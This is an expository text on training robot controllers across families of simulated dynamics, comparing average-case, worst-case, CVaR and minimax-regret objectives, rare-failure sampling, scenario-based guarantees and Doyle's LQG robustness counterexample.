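# Worst-case, average-case and risk-sensitive training over families of simulated dynamics

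## Simulators with uncertain parameters and three ways to train on them

Training on a family of simulated dynamics prepares a controller for a machine whose physical properties nobody knows exactly. An engineer who wants a robot to walk can let it practise in a simulator, where falls do no damage. But the simulator needs a value for every mass, friction coefficient and delay, and some of those values will be wrong. The engineer therefore varies them and looks for one controller that copes with the whole range. Coping can mean a good average result over the range, the best achievable result for the worst values in it, or a good average over some fraction of the range where results are worst. These three objectives can lead to different controllers, which fail on different machines.

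The average-case version is called domain randomization. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) list it among the most widely used methods for transferring controllers from simulation to hardware, and say it contributed to four-legged walking, in-hand manipulation and champion-level drone racing.

### A hopping robot with unknown mass and friction

The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) used it to study uncertain physics. The robot has four body parts and three joints, moves in a vertical plane, and should hop forward as fast as it can. At every time step, the controller receives twelve numbers describing the robot's position and motion and outputs three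 joint torques. The rule that computes the torques from these numbers is the policy, written π, which here is a small neural network.

The reward at each step is the forward speed, minus a small penalty for torque, plus a bonus of 1 for staying up. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or ends early if the torso sinks too low or tips too far. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and a return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper kept moving forward without falling.

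Now let ξ stand for the simulator parameters, here the torso mass and the friction of the ground. Rajeswaran and colleagues let the mass range from 3 to 9 and the friction coefficient from 1.5 to 2.5. Every pair of values gives a different simulator, and all of them together make up the family. Even with ξ fixed, returns differ from episode to episode, because the starting position varies and the policy may add random variation to its torques. The quantity to compare is therefore the expected return,

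J(π, ξ) = E[ r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) ], for policy π in the simulator with parameters ξ,

where r(t) is the reward at step t and T the number of steps. Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1. Control theory usually works with a cost and minimizes it, which reverses the signs and the words "best" and "worst" but nothing else.

The simplest way to choose a policy is to take the best estimate of ξ and train as if it were true, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. This worked badly on the hopper. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained separate policies for torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and with each one the hopper became unstable and fell when its torso mass differed even slightly from the one used in training.

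### The gap between simulator and robot

A simulator can differ from a robot in more than mass. Real motors lag behind their commands, links bend, gears have play, and battery voltage drops under load, but simulators often simplify or omit these effects. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) sorts the mismatches by whether they affect the robot's observations, how it carries out actions, which state follows, or the reward. Varying ξ helps directly with errors that some value of ξ can represent. A family that varies only mass and friction does not include a hopper whose leg flexes, so it takes experiments to find out whether training on that family helps with such a hopper.

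Papers also measure the gap in different ways. Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" only for the difference between the two environments, and "performance gap" for the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return on the real system. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares the policy's real return with that of the best possible policy for the real system. A small performance gap implies a good real return only if the return in simulation was good. For example, a hopper that collapses immediately in both environments has almost no performance gap, but a very large gap by Chen and colleagues' definition.

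### Three objectives

The engineer can describe beliefs about ξ with either a training distribution P or an uncertainty set Ξ. P assigns a probability to every region of parameter values, while Ξ specifies only which values to guard against, without their relative likelihoods.

With a distribution one can maximize the average return:

maximize over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from P.

The average-case objective is to find the policy with the highest average return over the simulators drawn in training. Domain randomization is the usual way to pursue it. The learner draws a new ξ, typically at the start of each episode, runs the policy, and adjusts it to increase the return.

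With a set one can maximize the minimum:

maximize over π: min J(π, ξ), over all ξ in Ξ.

In words: choose the policy whose return in its own least favourable simulator is highest. This is the worst-case or minimax objective.

Between them lies conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that came into reinforcement learning from finance. It needs a distribution, like the average, but looks only at the bad end of it. Let q(u) be the smallest number z such that J(π, ξ) is at most z with probability at least u. Then

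CVaR at level α = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α,

and the objective is to maximize this over π. In words: choose the policy with the highest mean return over the worst fraction α of cases. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, give the same definition, and note that for a continuous variable it equals the expected value given that the outcome falls at or below q(α). The integral also works when there are only a few cases. At α = 1 CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards zero it approaches the lowest return that P allows.

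A small calculation shows that the three training objectives can rank gaits differently. It uses three gaits and four settings of the hopper, each setting with probability one quarter. The returns are invented but similar in size to those of trained hoppers.

| Policy | Light torso, high friction | Light torso, low friction | Heavy torso, high friction | Heavy torso, low friction | Mean | Minimum | CVaR at level 0.5 |
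|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 3,700 | 3,600 | 3,500 | 1,000 | **2,950** | 1,000 | 2,250 |
| Slow gait | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,650 | **2,600** | 2,600 |
| Moderate gait | 3,100 | 3,000 | 2,900 | 2,400 | 2,850 | 2,400 | **2,650** |

The fast gait has the highest mean return because its lead in three settings outweighs its fall in the fourth. The slow gait never falls and has the highest minimum. With four equally likely settings, CVaR at level 0.5 is the mean of a gait's two lowest returns. The moderate gait ranks first by this measure, although it too tends to stumble late in the episode when the torso is heavy and the ground is slippery. At level 0.25, CVaR would be the lowest return alone, so the slow gait would rank first again.

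Changing the probabilities can change the ranking even if the robots and gaits stay the same. Suppose the heavy, slippery setting has probability 0.1 and the other three have 0.3 each. The worst half of the cases then consists mostly of settings in which the fast gait runs well, and the fast gait's CVaR at level 0.5 rises to 3,020, against 2,820 for the moderate gait and 2,620 for the slow one. An engineer who set α to 0.5 as a precaution would now get the fast gait, which is the one that falls. The minimum stays the same because it ignores probabilities, but it does depend on which settings Ξ includes. Adding a single setting with even less friction, in which the slow gait also slips, could change the worst-case choice, however improbable that setting is.

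P and Ξ are often guesses, but they can also be estimated from measurements. For a robot arm that pushes a puck, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, drew the mass of each link from between 0.25 and 4 times its default value. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, estimate a linear system from experiments and compute a region that contains the true parameters with high probability. This region is the Ξ for their robust controller, which is designed for the worst point in it, and the uniform distribution over the region is the P for their domain randomization. In either case there may be only one real robot, with one torso mass. P then expresses a degree of belief, and the average return over P is not the average of anything that will happen.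 For a product sold in thousands of slightly different copies, P could instead represent actual frequencies, and a failure in 2 per cent of the distribution would mean a failure in 2 per cent of the machines.

### Unknown parameters and noise within an episode

The torso mass is unknown but stays fixed throughout an episode, while wind gusts and sensor errors vary within it. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from imperfect knowledge and shrinks with experience, and the second kind aleatoric, because it remains even when the model is known. Their example is the navigation system of an automated taxi service. Traffic conditions are unknown at the start of each day, but the system learns which roads are busy as it gathers experience. The delay at the next traffic light is still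 random.

J(π, ξ) is an expectation over the noise within an episode, so a CVaR of J guards against unlucky parameters but not unlucky episodes. Suppose a gait returns 3,000 in nine episodes out of ten and 500 in the tenth, whatever the mass and friction. Then J is 2,750 in every setting, and so are its mean, its minimum and its CVaR at any level. The CVaR of single-episode returns at level 0.1, however, is 500. Papers call both quantities CVaR. Mead and colleagues apply it to single-episode returns, as do Rigter and colleagues, who aim to cover both kinds of uncertainty at once. The objective that Rajeswaran and colleagues write down is a CVaR over simulators.

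Whether a quantity counts as a parameter or as noise is partly the programmer's choice. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues report in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that drawing parameters once per episode is the most common practice, though it lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing them at every step would increase the variance and can produce impossible physics. For example, if the cubes in a stack change size between steps, they separate or overlap. Peng and colleagues kept masses and damping fixed for each episode but varied the delay between actions at every step, around a typical size that was also fixed for the episode. That typical size is part of ξ, and the individual delays are noise.

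### Policies with and without memory

Under all three objectives, the policy must act without observing ξ. The simulator stores the torso mass, for example, but the robot cannot supply that value to the policy. Chen and colleagues describe domain randomization as a problem in which a simulator is drawn at random at the start of each episode and the policy acts in it to the end without being told which one it is. They point out that the best policy then generally depends on the history of the episode, whereas in a single known simulator the current state is enough.

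For example, the hopper's twelve numbers include velocities but not accelerations, so a heavy torso and a light one can look identical at a single instant. A policy that retains the last few states and torques can infer something about the mass by comparing the torques with the motion that followed. The inference is only partial, because different combinations of mass, friction and damping can produce similar motion. It also takes time, so it can't help a robot that slips on its first landing.

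Peng and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on a real robot arm. A network with internal memory pushed the puck to its target in 89 per cent of 28 trials, while a network that saw only the current state succeeded in 67 per cent of 12 trials. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so the hardware result alone is weak support for memory. The network with memory also did better in simulation, succeeding 91 per cent of the time against 83 per cent over 100 trials.

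### Origins

The worst-case objective is the oldest of the three in engineering. Robust control theory developed from the late 1970s as a way for engineers to design feedback systems with explicit modelling errors and guarantee performance despite them, typically using a set of possible systems without probabilities. Some control theorists did use probabilities. Fujinami and colleagues cite Stengel and Ray's randomized robustness analysis from 1991 and an average-performance criterion that Vidyasagar proposed in 2001.

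In robotics, Muratore and colleagues trace domain randomization to Jakobi, who in 1995 added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what they call arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a robot. The name is usually credited to Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), whose *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* dealt with vision, not dynamics. They randomized textures, lights and camera positions in crude rendered images, and obtained a detector that located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They hypothesized that with enough variation in simulation, the real world would look like one more variation. They also cited earlier work that had varied physics, and later in 2017 Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters of the arm-and-puck simulator and ran the resulting policy on the arm with no further training. EPOpt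 (2016) updates the policy only on the worst-scoring fraction of sampled episodes, and was presented as a softer version of the max–min objective of robust control. The average-case formulation has since returned to control theory. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) minimizes the expected cost over a distribution of linear systems, and admits only controllers that stabilize all of them.

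### Kinds of evidence

The arguments for and against each objective rest on four kinds of evidence, each with different limitations. A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including untested systems, but the assumptions are strong. Fujinami and colleagues prove their results for linear systems, and Chen and colleagues assume that the real system belongs to the simulated family.

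Experiments in simulation drop the assumption of linearity. The experimenter knows the true ξ, can repeat an episode thousands of times, and can measure J(π, ξ) over a grid of masses and frictions. But the test simulator usually shares its physics engine with the training simulators, so a good score shows robustness to the parameters varied and gives little evidence of robustness to flexing legs or falling battery voltage.

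Deliberately searching for failures means looking for parameters or disturbances that make an already trained policy fail. A confirmed failure proves that the policy can fail, at least in that simulator, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the search may have missed the cases where it does.

Trials on hardware are the only tests that contain all the physics the simulator omitted, but they are few. Even if Peng and colleagues' arm had succeeded in all 28 of its trials, a true failure rate of 10 per cent would still have been compatible with the result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Aljalbout and colleagues add that a success rate does not show where or why a policy fails, and that two policies with the same rate can differ a good deal in robustness.

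## Which failures each objective accepts, and which ones sampling misses

A policy can have a high average return and still fail completely in a small part of the family. Whether training removes such a failure depends on the objective, how probable the failing simulators are, and how much return the policy would lose elsewhere by handling them.

### A rule for two policies

Suppose policy A earns a return of R in every simulator outside a rare regime, which has probability q under the training distribution. Inside that regime, A earns only R − L. Policy B moves more cautiously and never fails, but it earns only R − c in every simulator.

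A has a mean return of R − qL and B has a mean return of R − c, so B's mean is higher only if qL exceeds c.

For CVaR at level α, take the case where q is at most α. A's worst fraction α then contains the whole regime, plus a remainder of size α − q in which A earns R. Its mean over that fraction is

[ q(R − L) + (α − q)R ] / α = R − qL/α,

and B has the higher CVaR only if qL/α exceeds c. If q is larger than α, the worst fraction lies entirely inside the regime and A's CVaR is simply R − L.

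The minimum is R − L for A and R − c for B, so B has the higher minimum whenever L exceeds c, no matter how small q is.

Suppose R and L are both 3,000, so that A's return in the regime is zero, and that q is 0.001 and c is 30. B is then a hopper that is 1 per cent worse everywhere but never falls.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,997 | 2,970 | A |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | 2,970 | 2,970 | tie |
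| CVaR at level 0.01 | 2,700 | 2,970 | B |
| Minimum | 0 | 2,970 | B |

The fall lowers the average by 3 points and caution lowers it by 30, so average-case training doesn't remove the fall. CVaR multiplies the loss from the fall by 1/α. The two policies therefore tie at α = qL/c, which is 0.1 here, and CVaR favours B only when α is smaller. An engineer can't use this formula to set α in advance, because q and L describe a failure that nobody has found yet.

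In a fleet of 10,000 machines drawn from P, policy A would leave about ten unable to walk. Whether 1 per cent more speed in the others justifies those failures depends on what the machines are used for, which the reward function may not reflect. The hopper's episode ends when it falls, so the most it can lose is roughly the return it would have earned. If a fall wrecks the robot, the engineer can add a penalty of 30,000 for falling. That raises L to 33,000 and qL to 33, and B now has the higher mean as well. In linear quadratic control, an unstable system has infinite cost, as Fujinami and colleagues note, so minimising the average cost already rules out any controller that has a positive probability of leaving a system drawn from the distribution unstable.

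The probabilities of rare failures also add up. Suppose there are twenty separate regimes like this one, and guarding against each lowers the score by another 30 points in every simulator. Each guard still prevents an average loss of only 3 points. The policy with the highest mean therefore has no guards. It scores 2,940 on average and fails in 2 per cent of simulators, while the policy with the highest minimum has all twenty guards and scores 2,400 in every simulator.

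### Unwinnable and implausible simulators

The worst-case objective has the opposite fault. Suppose Ξ includes a simulator with a torso too heavy for the motors to hold up. In that simulator, a hopping policy falls after 50 steps and returns about 50, while a policy that stands still lasts 60 steps and returns 60. In every other simulator, hopping returns 3,000 and standing returns 1,000. The worst-case objective selects the standing policy because its minimum return is higher. This loses 2,000 points in every other simulator to gain about 10 in one that no policy can handle.

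*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) gives a minimal version of the same example. One policy scores 0 in two environments, and another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. A worst-case objective prefers the policy that achieves nothing, because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1.

Dennis and colleagues also produced the effect on the simulated hopper. A learned adversary added torques to the robot's joints at every time step, and over 300 rounds of training its strength rose from a tenth of the robot's own to equal it. At full strength, the adversary could make hopping impossible. The policy's reward fell to zero and stayed there, and the policy later did badly in tests with varied masses and frictions. Dennis and colleagues had deliberately left the adversary unconstrained after the 300 rounds, so the experiment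 is evidence against using too large an uncertainty set, but it provides little evidence about worst-case training with a well-chosen one.

An implausible simulator does similar harm even if some policy can cope with it, because the minimum ignores q.

### Minimax regret

One way to deal with unwinnable simulators is to judge a policy in each simulator against the best that any policy could do there. The shortfall is the regret,

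regret(π, ξ) = max J(π′, ξ) − J(π, ξ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′,

and the objective is to make the largest regret over Ξ as small as possible. In the heavy-torso example, the hopping policy has a regret of 10 in the hopeless simulator and none elsewhere. Standing still has a regret of 2,000 in all the others, so minimax regret selects the hopping policy. If the fast, slow and moderate hopper gaits compared earlier were the only ones available, their largest regrets would be 1,600, 1,000 and 600, and minimax regret would select the moderate gait.

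Dennis and colleagues match each training method to a classical rule for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. Uniform domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, worst-case training to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and minimax regret to a rule Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Fujinami and colleagues' robust controller also minimizes the largest regret, a choice they call nonstandard and made because it simplifies the analysis.

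Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds in every simulator where success is possible, given two assumptions. The first is that every achievable return counts as either a success or a failure, and the gap C between the lowest success and the highest failure is wider than the spread within either group. The second is that some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is below C everywhere, because its return falls in the same group as the best policy's return in each simulator. Any policy that fails where success is possible has a regret of at least C there, so its maximum regret is higher.

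The average gives no such guarantee, and changing the settings' probabilities cannot always provide one. In another of their examples, five risky policies each earn 100 in four of five settings and 0 in the fifth, with each policy failing in a different setting. A sixth, safe policy earns 75 in every setting, which counts as success. For any probabilities, the risky policies' means average 80, so at least one of them has a higher mean than the safe policy. The safe policy's largest regret is 25, while each risky policy's is 100.

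However, the guarantee depends on excluding mixtures of policies. A policy that picks one of the five risky policies at random at the start of each episode has an expected return of 80 in every setting. Its minimum is higher than the safe policy's and its largest regret is only 20, yet it fails in one episode out of five, because J averages over randomness within the simulator, including the policy's own. The theorem's assumption that every achievable return is clearly a success or clearly a failure rules out this case.

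Minimax regret also doesn't correct for implausible simulators. In the rare regime of the A and B example, B is the best policy, so A's regret there is L − c. Outside the regime, B's regret is c. B therefore has the smaller maximum regret whenever L exceeds 2c, again regardless of q. With L at 3,000 and c at 1,400, minimax regret selects B, which gives up almost half the return everywhere to guard against a regime whose probability may be one in a million.

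In practice, regret has to be estimated, because nobody knows the best policy for each simulator. PAIRED, by Dennis and colleagues, trains a second policy alongside the first, together with an adversary that looks for environments where the second does much better. The adversary gains nothing from an unwinnable environment, since both policies fail in it. If all three reach an equilibrium in which the second policy and the adversary are jointly doing their best, the first policy has minimax regret, but training may not converge to such an equilibrium. On two hand-built mazes far harder than typical random ones, with 50 trials each, PAIRED policies solved 40 and 18 per cent of trials, policies from worst-case training solved 10 and 0 per cent, and those from domain randomization solved none. These are navigation tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about uncertain physics.

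Hidden parameters also cause a problem that *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls regret stagnation. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the policy, and the correct turn earns 1 while the wrong one earns −1. The policy can only guess, so its regret is 1 and no training will reduce it. Ordinary mazes in the same family give a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret never reaches 1. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore keeps presenting the T-shaped mazes, and the policy may never learn the ordinary ones. The same could happen if a heavy and a light torso needed opposite reactions but the policy couldn't tell them apart until the first landing. To address this, Beukman and colleagues fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the highest-regret environments, minimize the largest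 regret over the remaining environments, and repeat. They prove for finite problems that this preserves the original guarantee on worst-case regret. In experiments with a lot of unavoidable regret, the policy kept learning where standard methods stalled.

Part of the regret comes from committing to one policy before seeing the machine. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes an actuator whose unknown slip p lies between 0 and 1. The designer can choose any of nine evenly spaced calibrations, and a calibration x succeeds with probability 1 − (p − x)². The best single choice is x = 1/2, which has a regret of 1/4 if p turns out to be 0 or 1. With three calibrations to choose from after deployment, the largest regret is 1/16, and with five it is 1/64. These figures assume that the best calibration in the set is chosen.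 In a simulated data-centre cooling task with ten policies, only about half of the runs had found the best one after 10,000 iterations, although the policies recommended by then were almost as good.

Minimax-regret policies are also hard to compute. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that they say solves the problem exactly and efficiently if the uncertainty about each action in each state is independent of the rest. This is hard to reconcile with a proof by Engelen and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard even with that independence, which rules out an efficient general algorithm under standard assumptions. In the earlier argument, an adversary chooses the uncertain quantities separately at each step. But the best achievable return from any state depends on all of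 them together, so the separate choices may not add up to the regret in any single simulator. Rigter and colleagues also hold that a deterministic policy is enough in this case, while Engelen and colleagues construct cases where the best policy has to mix two actions. Rigter and colleagues' algorithm is probably best regarded as an approximation.

### How often random draws miss a rare regime

So far the means, CVaRs and minima have been exact. A learner only has estimates of them from the simulators it happens to draw. One draw from P misses a regime of probability q with probability 1 − q, and N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. To keep that probability at or below δ, one needs

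N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − q)),

which for small q is close to ln(1/δ)/q. With q at 0.001, a batch of 240 simulators includes the regime with a probability of about 21 per cent. To see it at least once with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,603 draws.

Ordinary conditions can produce a value like 0.001. Suppose a policy fails only when the torso is heavy, the ground is slippery and the motor delay is long. If each condition means the worst tenth of a parameter's range, and the parameters are drawn independently, then q is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. A failure that needs six such conditions has a probability of one in a million, and it takes about 4.6 million draws to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

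A small α doesn't help if the regime is missing from the batch. In the example, policy A's true CVaR at level 0.01 is 2,700, below B's 2,970. The estimate from a batch of 240 simulators uses the worst 1 per cent, or 2.4 simulators. The regime is absent from 79 per cent of batches, and in those A's estimate is 3,000, so A looks better than B. If the regime appears once, A's estimate drops to 1,750. The average estimate is about right, but most batches rank the two policies in the wrong order.

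Sampling can mislead training on the mean in the same way. Suppose L rises to 60,000, perhaps because a fall now destroys expensive equipment. Then qL is 60, twice the return that B gives up by being cautious, so B has the higher mean. Yet 79 per cent of batches still contain no sign of the failure, and A scores higher on them. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, call such cases significant rare events. One of their examples is a robot that is occasionally much nearer to an obstacle than it estimates. They argue that random sampling will not show a learner these events often enough for it to respond properly, and their method chooses which parameters to simulate instead of drawing them from P. A long training run does sample the failure regime many times, so their claim is about how much a learner can gain from scattered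 encounters, which only experiments can settle.

The failures in the two versions of the example need different fixes. When L is 3,000, average-case training doesn't prevent the fall even with unlimited data, and only a different objective or reward would. When L is 60,000, the objective is adequate, and the engineer needs more draws or better-placed ones.

### Stochastic robustness

Control theorists began to count random failures systematically in the 1980s. Stengel and Ryan, in *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems* (1989), define a controller's robustness by its probability of instability. The test is quick for a linear system. Each trial draws the parameters from P, computes the eigenvalues of the system with its controller attached, and counts the system as unstable if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. The share of unstable draws estimates the probability. They saw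 this as a remedy for deterministic guarantees that were often too conservative and only loosely tied to the physical parameters. Ryan's later work appears under the name Ray, including Ray and Stengel's *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness*.

In one of their examples, the result depends strongly on P. The controller comes from a textbook counterexample by John Doyle. It was designed by a standard optimal method but tolerates very little error. They varied a single parameter μ, the strength of the control's effect relative to its nominal value of 1. The system is stable for μ between 0.9243 and 1.0625.

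| Training distribution for μ | Probability of instability |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0.969, standard deviation 0.094 | 0.48 |
| Uniform from 0.875 to 1.0625 | 0.27 |
| Uniform just inside the stability limits | 0 |

The controller is the same in each row, and so are the values of μ at which it fails.

A controller can still fail when its estimated probability of instability is zero. Ryan and Stengel, in *Stochastic Stability and Performance Robustness of Linear Multivariable Systems* (1990), tested a controller for a flexible robot arm with 14 uncertain parameters, most of them drawn uniformly from within 25 per cent of their nominal values. They found no instability in 50,000 draws. By the formula above, this gives 95 per cent confidence that the true probability of instability is below about 0.006 per cent under the sampled distribution. They also checked all 16,384 combinations of extreme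 values and found none unstable. But in 18 per cent of 500 simulated responses to a step command, the path of the arm's tip went outside the acceptable limits.

Vidyasagar and Blondel (2001), in *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems*, explain why such tests are attractive in theory. Deciding whether every system in a box of parameter values is stable is NP-hard, but sampling can test the easier condition that all but a fraction q of the box, as measured by P, is stable. If N satisfies the bound above and every sampled system is stable, this condition holds with confidence 1 − δ. The test never rejects a controller that is stable everywhere in the box, but it can pass one that fails somewhere in it.

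The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters, whereas the number of grid points grows exponentially with it. Estimating the failure probability itself, however, can take many draws. By the Chernoff bound, which Vidyasagar and Blondel also use, estimating it to within 0.001 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 2.6 million.

### Choosing a controller from the same draws

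The bound for a fixed controller no longer holds if the engineer uses the draws to choose the controller. With enough candidates, one of them may do well on the sampled simulators by luck. For a finite list of M candidates, dividing δ by M corrects for this and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). With a thousand candidates, the number of draws needed rises from 4,603 to about 11,500.

When a controller's gains are continuously adjustable, there are infinitely many candidates. For this case, Vidyasagar and Blondel use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how many different patterns of success and failure the candidates can produce on a set of systems. If it is finite, then with enough draws the sampled failure rate is close to the true one for every candidate at once, and the engineer can search among them freely. Their general bound requires more than 200,000 draws for a dimension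 of 10, an error of 0.1 and 99 per cent confidence. In *Randomized algorithms for robust controller synthesis using statistical learning theory*, Vidyasagar (2001) applies this kind of theory to controller design and accepts methods that give approximate solutions and work most of the time.

The scenario approach needs far fewer draws, at the price of stronger conditions. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, replace an infinite set of constraints with a random sample of them. For a worst-case problem, this means drawing N systems from P and choosing the controller whose highest cost among those N is lowest. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state the main theorem. If the design has d adjustable variables, counting the cost bound itself as one, and

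N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d),

then with probability at least 1 − β the chosen controller exceeds that cost bound on at most a fraction ε of systems drawn from P. They also give a sharper condition, which for d = 1 reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, the same bound as for seeing a rare regime at least once.

The theorem requires independent draws from P and a problem that is convex in the design variables. Convexity means the cost has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. The cost may depend on the uncertain parameters in any way. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) explains that convexity matters because at most d of the sampled constraints then determine the solution, so the other draws test it. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) also assumes that the sampled problem has a single solution.

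A neural network policy satisfies neither condition, because its return is not a concave function of its weights and many sets of weights compute the same policy. Even if the theorem did apply, a network with 5,000 weights would need about 10 million draws for ε = 0.001. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) extends the method to some non-convex problems and points out that the original guarantee covers only the optimal solution of the sampled problem. Reinforcement learning seldom finds that solution. Control researchers still use the method, for instance in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) and *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026).

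For a neural network, it is simpler to train the policy by any method and then test the finished policy on fresh draws from P. The bound for a fixed controller then applies, whatever the size of the network. If the policy passes 4,603 new draws without a failure, the engineer can be 99 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1 per cent of draws from P. If it doesn't pass and the engineer retrains it, the next test needs new draws, and repeated attempts reduce the confidence unless the engineer makes each test stricter.

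### What a violation probability leaves open

All of these methods bound a violation probability, the probability under P of drawing a system on which the controller misses its target. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) places scenario design between worst-case design and designs that allow a fixed violation probability. Campi and colleagues acknowledge that scenario design trades robustness against every situation for robustness against a large majority.

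A violation probability does not depend on the size of the loss L, although CVaR and the mean both do. Suppose the target is success in 99 per cent of simulators. An unbroken run of 459 successes certifies this with 99 per cent confidence. Policy A, which fails in 0.1 per cent of simulators, meets the target and passes this test 63 per cent of the time. Both facts would still hold if the loss from each failure were 3 million instead of 3,000.

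The bound also holds only for P. If the machines built come from a distribution that gives no region more than five times its probability under P, their failure rate is at most 5ε. Without such a limit there is no bound, because every machine built could lie in the failing region. Campi and colleagues let P represent either how likely situations are or how much weight the designer gives them, and in the second case ε is not a failure rate.

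Their worked example shows how P can give little weight even to the designer's best guess, the nominal system. The task is to choose two gains that suppress noise in a system whose four coefficients depend on two uncertain quantities. Campi and colleagues drew these quantities uniformly from a square around their nominal values. With ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻¹⁰ and three design variables, the theorem requires 5,206 draws, and the resulting controller keeps the output variance below 1.16 on at least 99 per cent of systems. One coefficient is 0.45 at the centre of the square but rises so steeply that it is almost 0.95 nearly everywhere else. Systems where it is noticeably below 0.95, including the nominal system, make up only about a quarter of one per cent of the draws. The theorem would therefore have allowed the controller to exceed its bound on all of these systems. The controller stays within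 the bound on the nominal system, where the variance works out at about 0.12, compared with zero for a controller designed for that system alone.

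## Worst-case and risk-sensitive design in linear control theory

For linear systems, engineers can often compute the best controller from equations, without sampling simulators. Most of this theory dates from the 1960s to the 1980s. It shows exactly how a controller with the best average performance can still be fragile, and how much of that performance an engineer gives up by designing for the worst case.

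### Quadratic cost and Gaussian noise

A linear system has the form

ẋ = Ax + Bu + w,  y = Cx + v,

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the control, y the measurement, and w and v are noise. The usual cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q penalizes distance from the target state, here zero, and R penalizes control effort. If w and v are Gaussian white noise of known intensity, finding the controller with the lowest average cost is the linear quadratic Gaussian problem, or LQG.

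The blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) explains that the solution has two parts, which the engineer can design separately. A Kalman filter estimates the state by running a copy of the model alongside the real system. It corrects the copy by a gain K times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. A linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, then sets the control input u = −Lx̂, where x̂ is the estimate and L is the gain that would be best if the state were known exactly. Both gains come from Riccati equations, which are quadratic equations for an unknown matrix.

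With exact state measurements, a linear-quadratic regulator with a single control input stays stable if the actuator pushes more than half as hard as the model assumes, with no upper limit. Control theorists proved this in the 1970s. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

### Doyle's counterexample

His system has two states, one control and one measurement:

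ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

In matrix form, with semicolons between rows, A = [1, 1; 0, 1], B = [0; 1] and C = [1, 0]. The noise w has intensity σ and enters both states equally, and v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Without control, the state grows exponentially.

Solving the two Riccati equations gives L = f[1, 1] and K = d[1; 1], with

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

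Now suppose the real actuator pushes m times as hard as the model assumes. The filter still predicts the motion as if m were 1, so its estimate drifts away from the true state. Leaving out the noise, and writing x̂₁ and x̂₂ for the estimates, the true and estimated states together follow four equations:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂
dx₂/dt = x₂ − mf(x̂₁ + x̂₂)
dx̂₁/dt = x̂₁ + x̂₂ + d(x₁ − x̂₁)
dx̂₂/dt = x̂₂ − f(x̂₁ + x̂₂) + d(x₁ − x̂₁)

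The factor m appears in the second equation, for the real motion, but not in the fourth, for the filter's prediction. The combined system is stable only if all four eigenvalues of its matrix have negative real parts. The eigenvalues are the roots of

s⁴ + (d+f−4)s³ + (6−2d−2f+df)s² + (d+f−4+2(m−1)df)s + 1+(1−m)df.

The constant term is the product of the four roots, and it has to be positive if the system is stable. This requires

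m < 1 + 1/(df).

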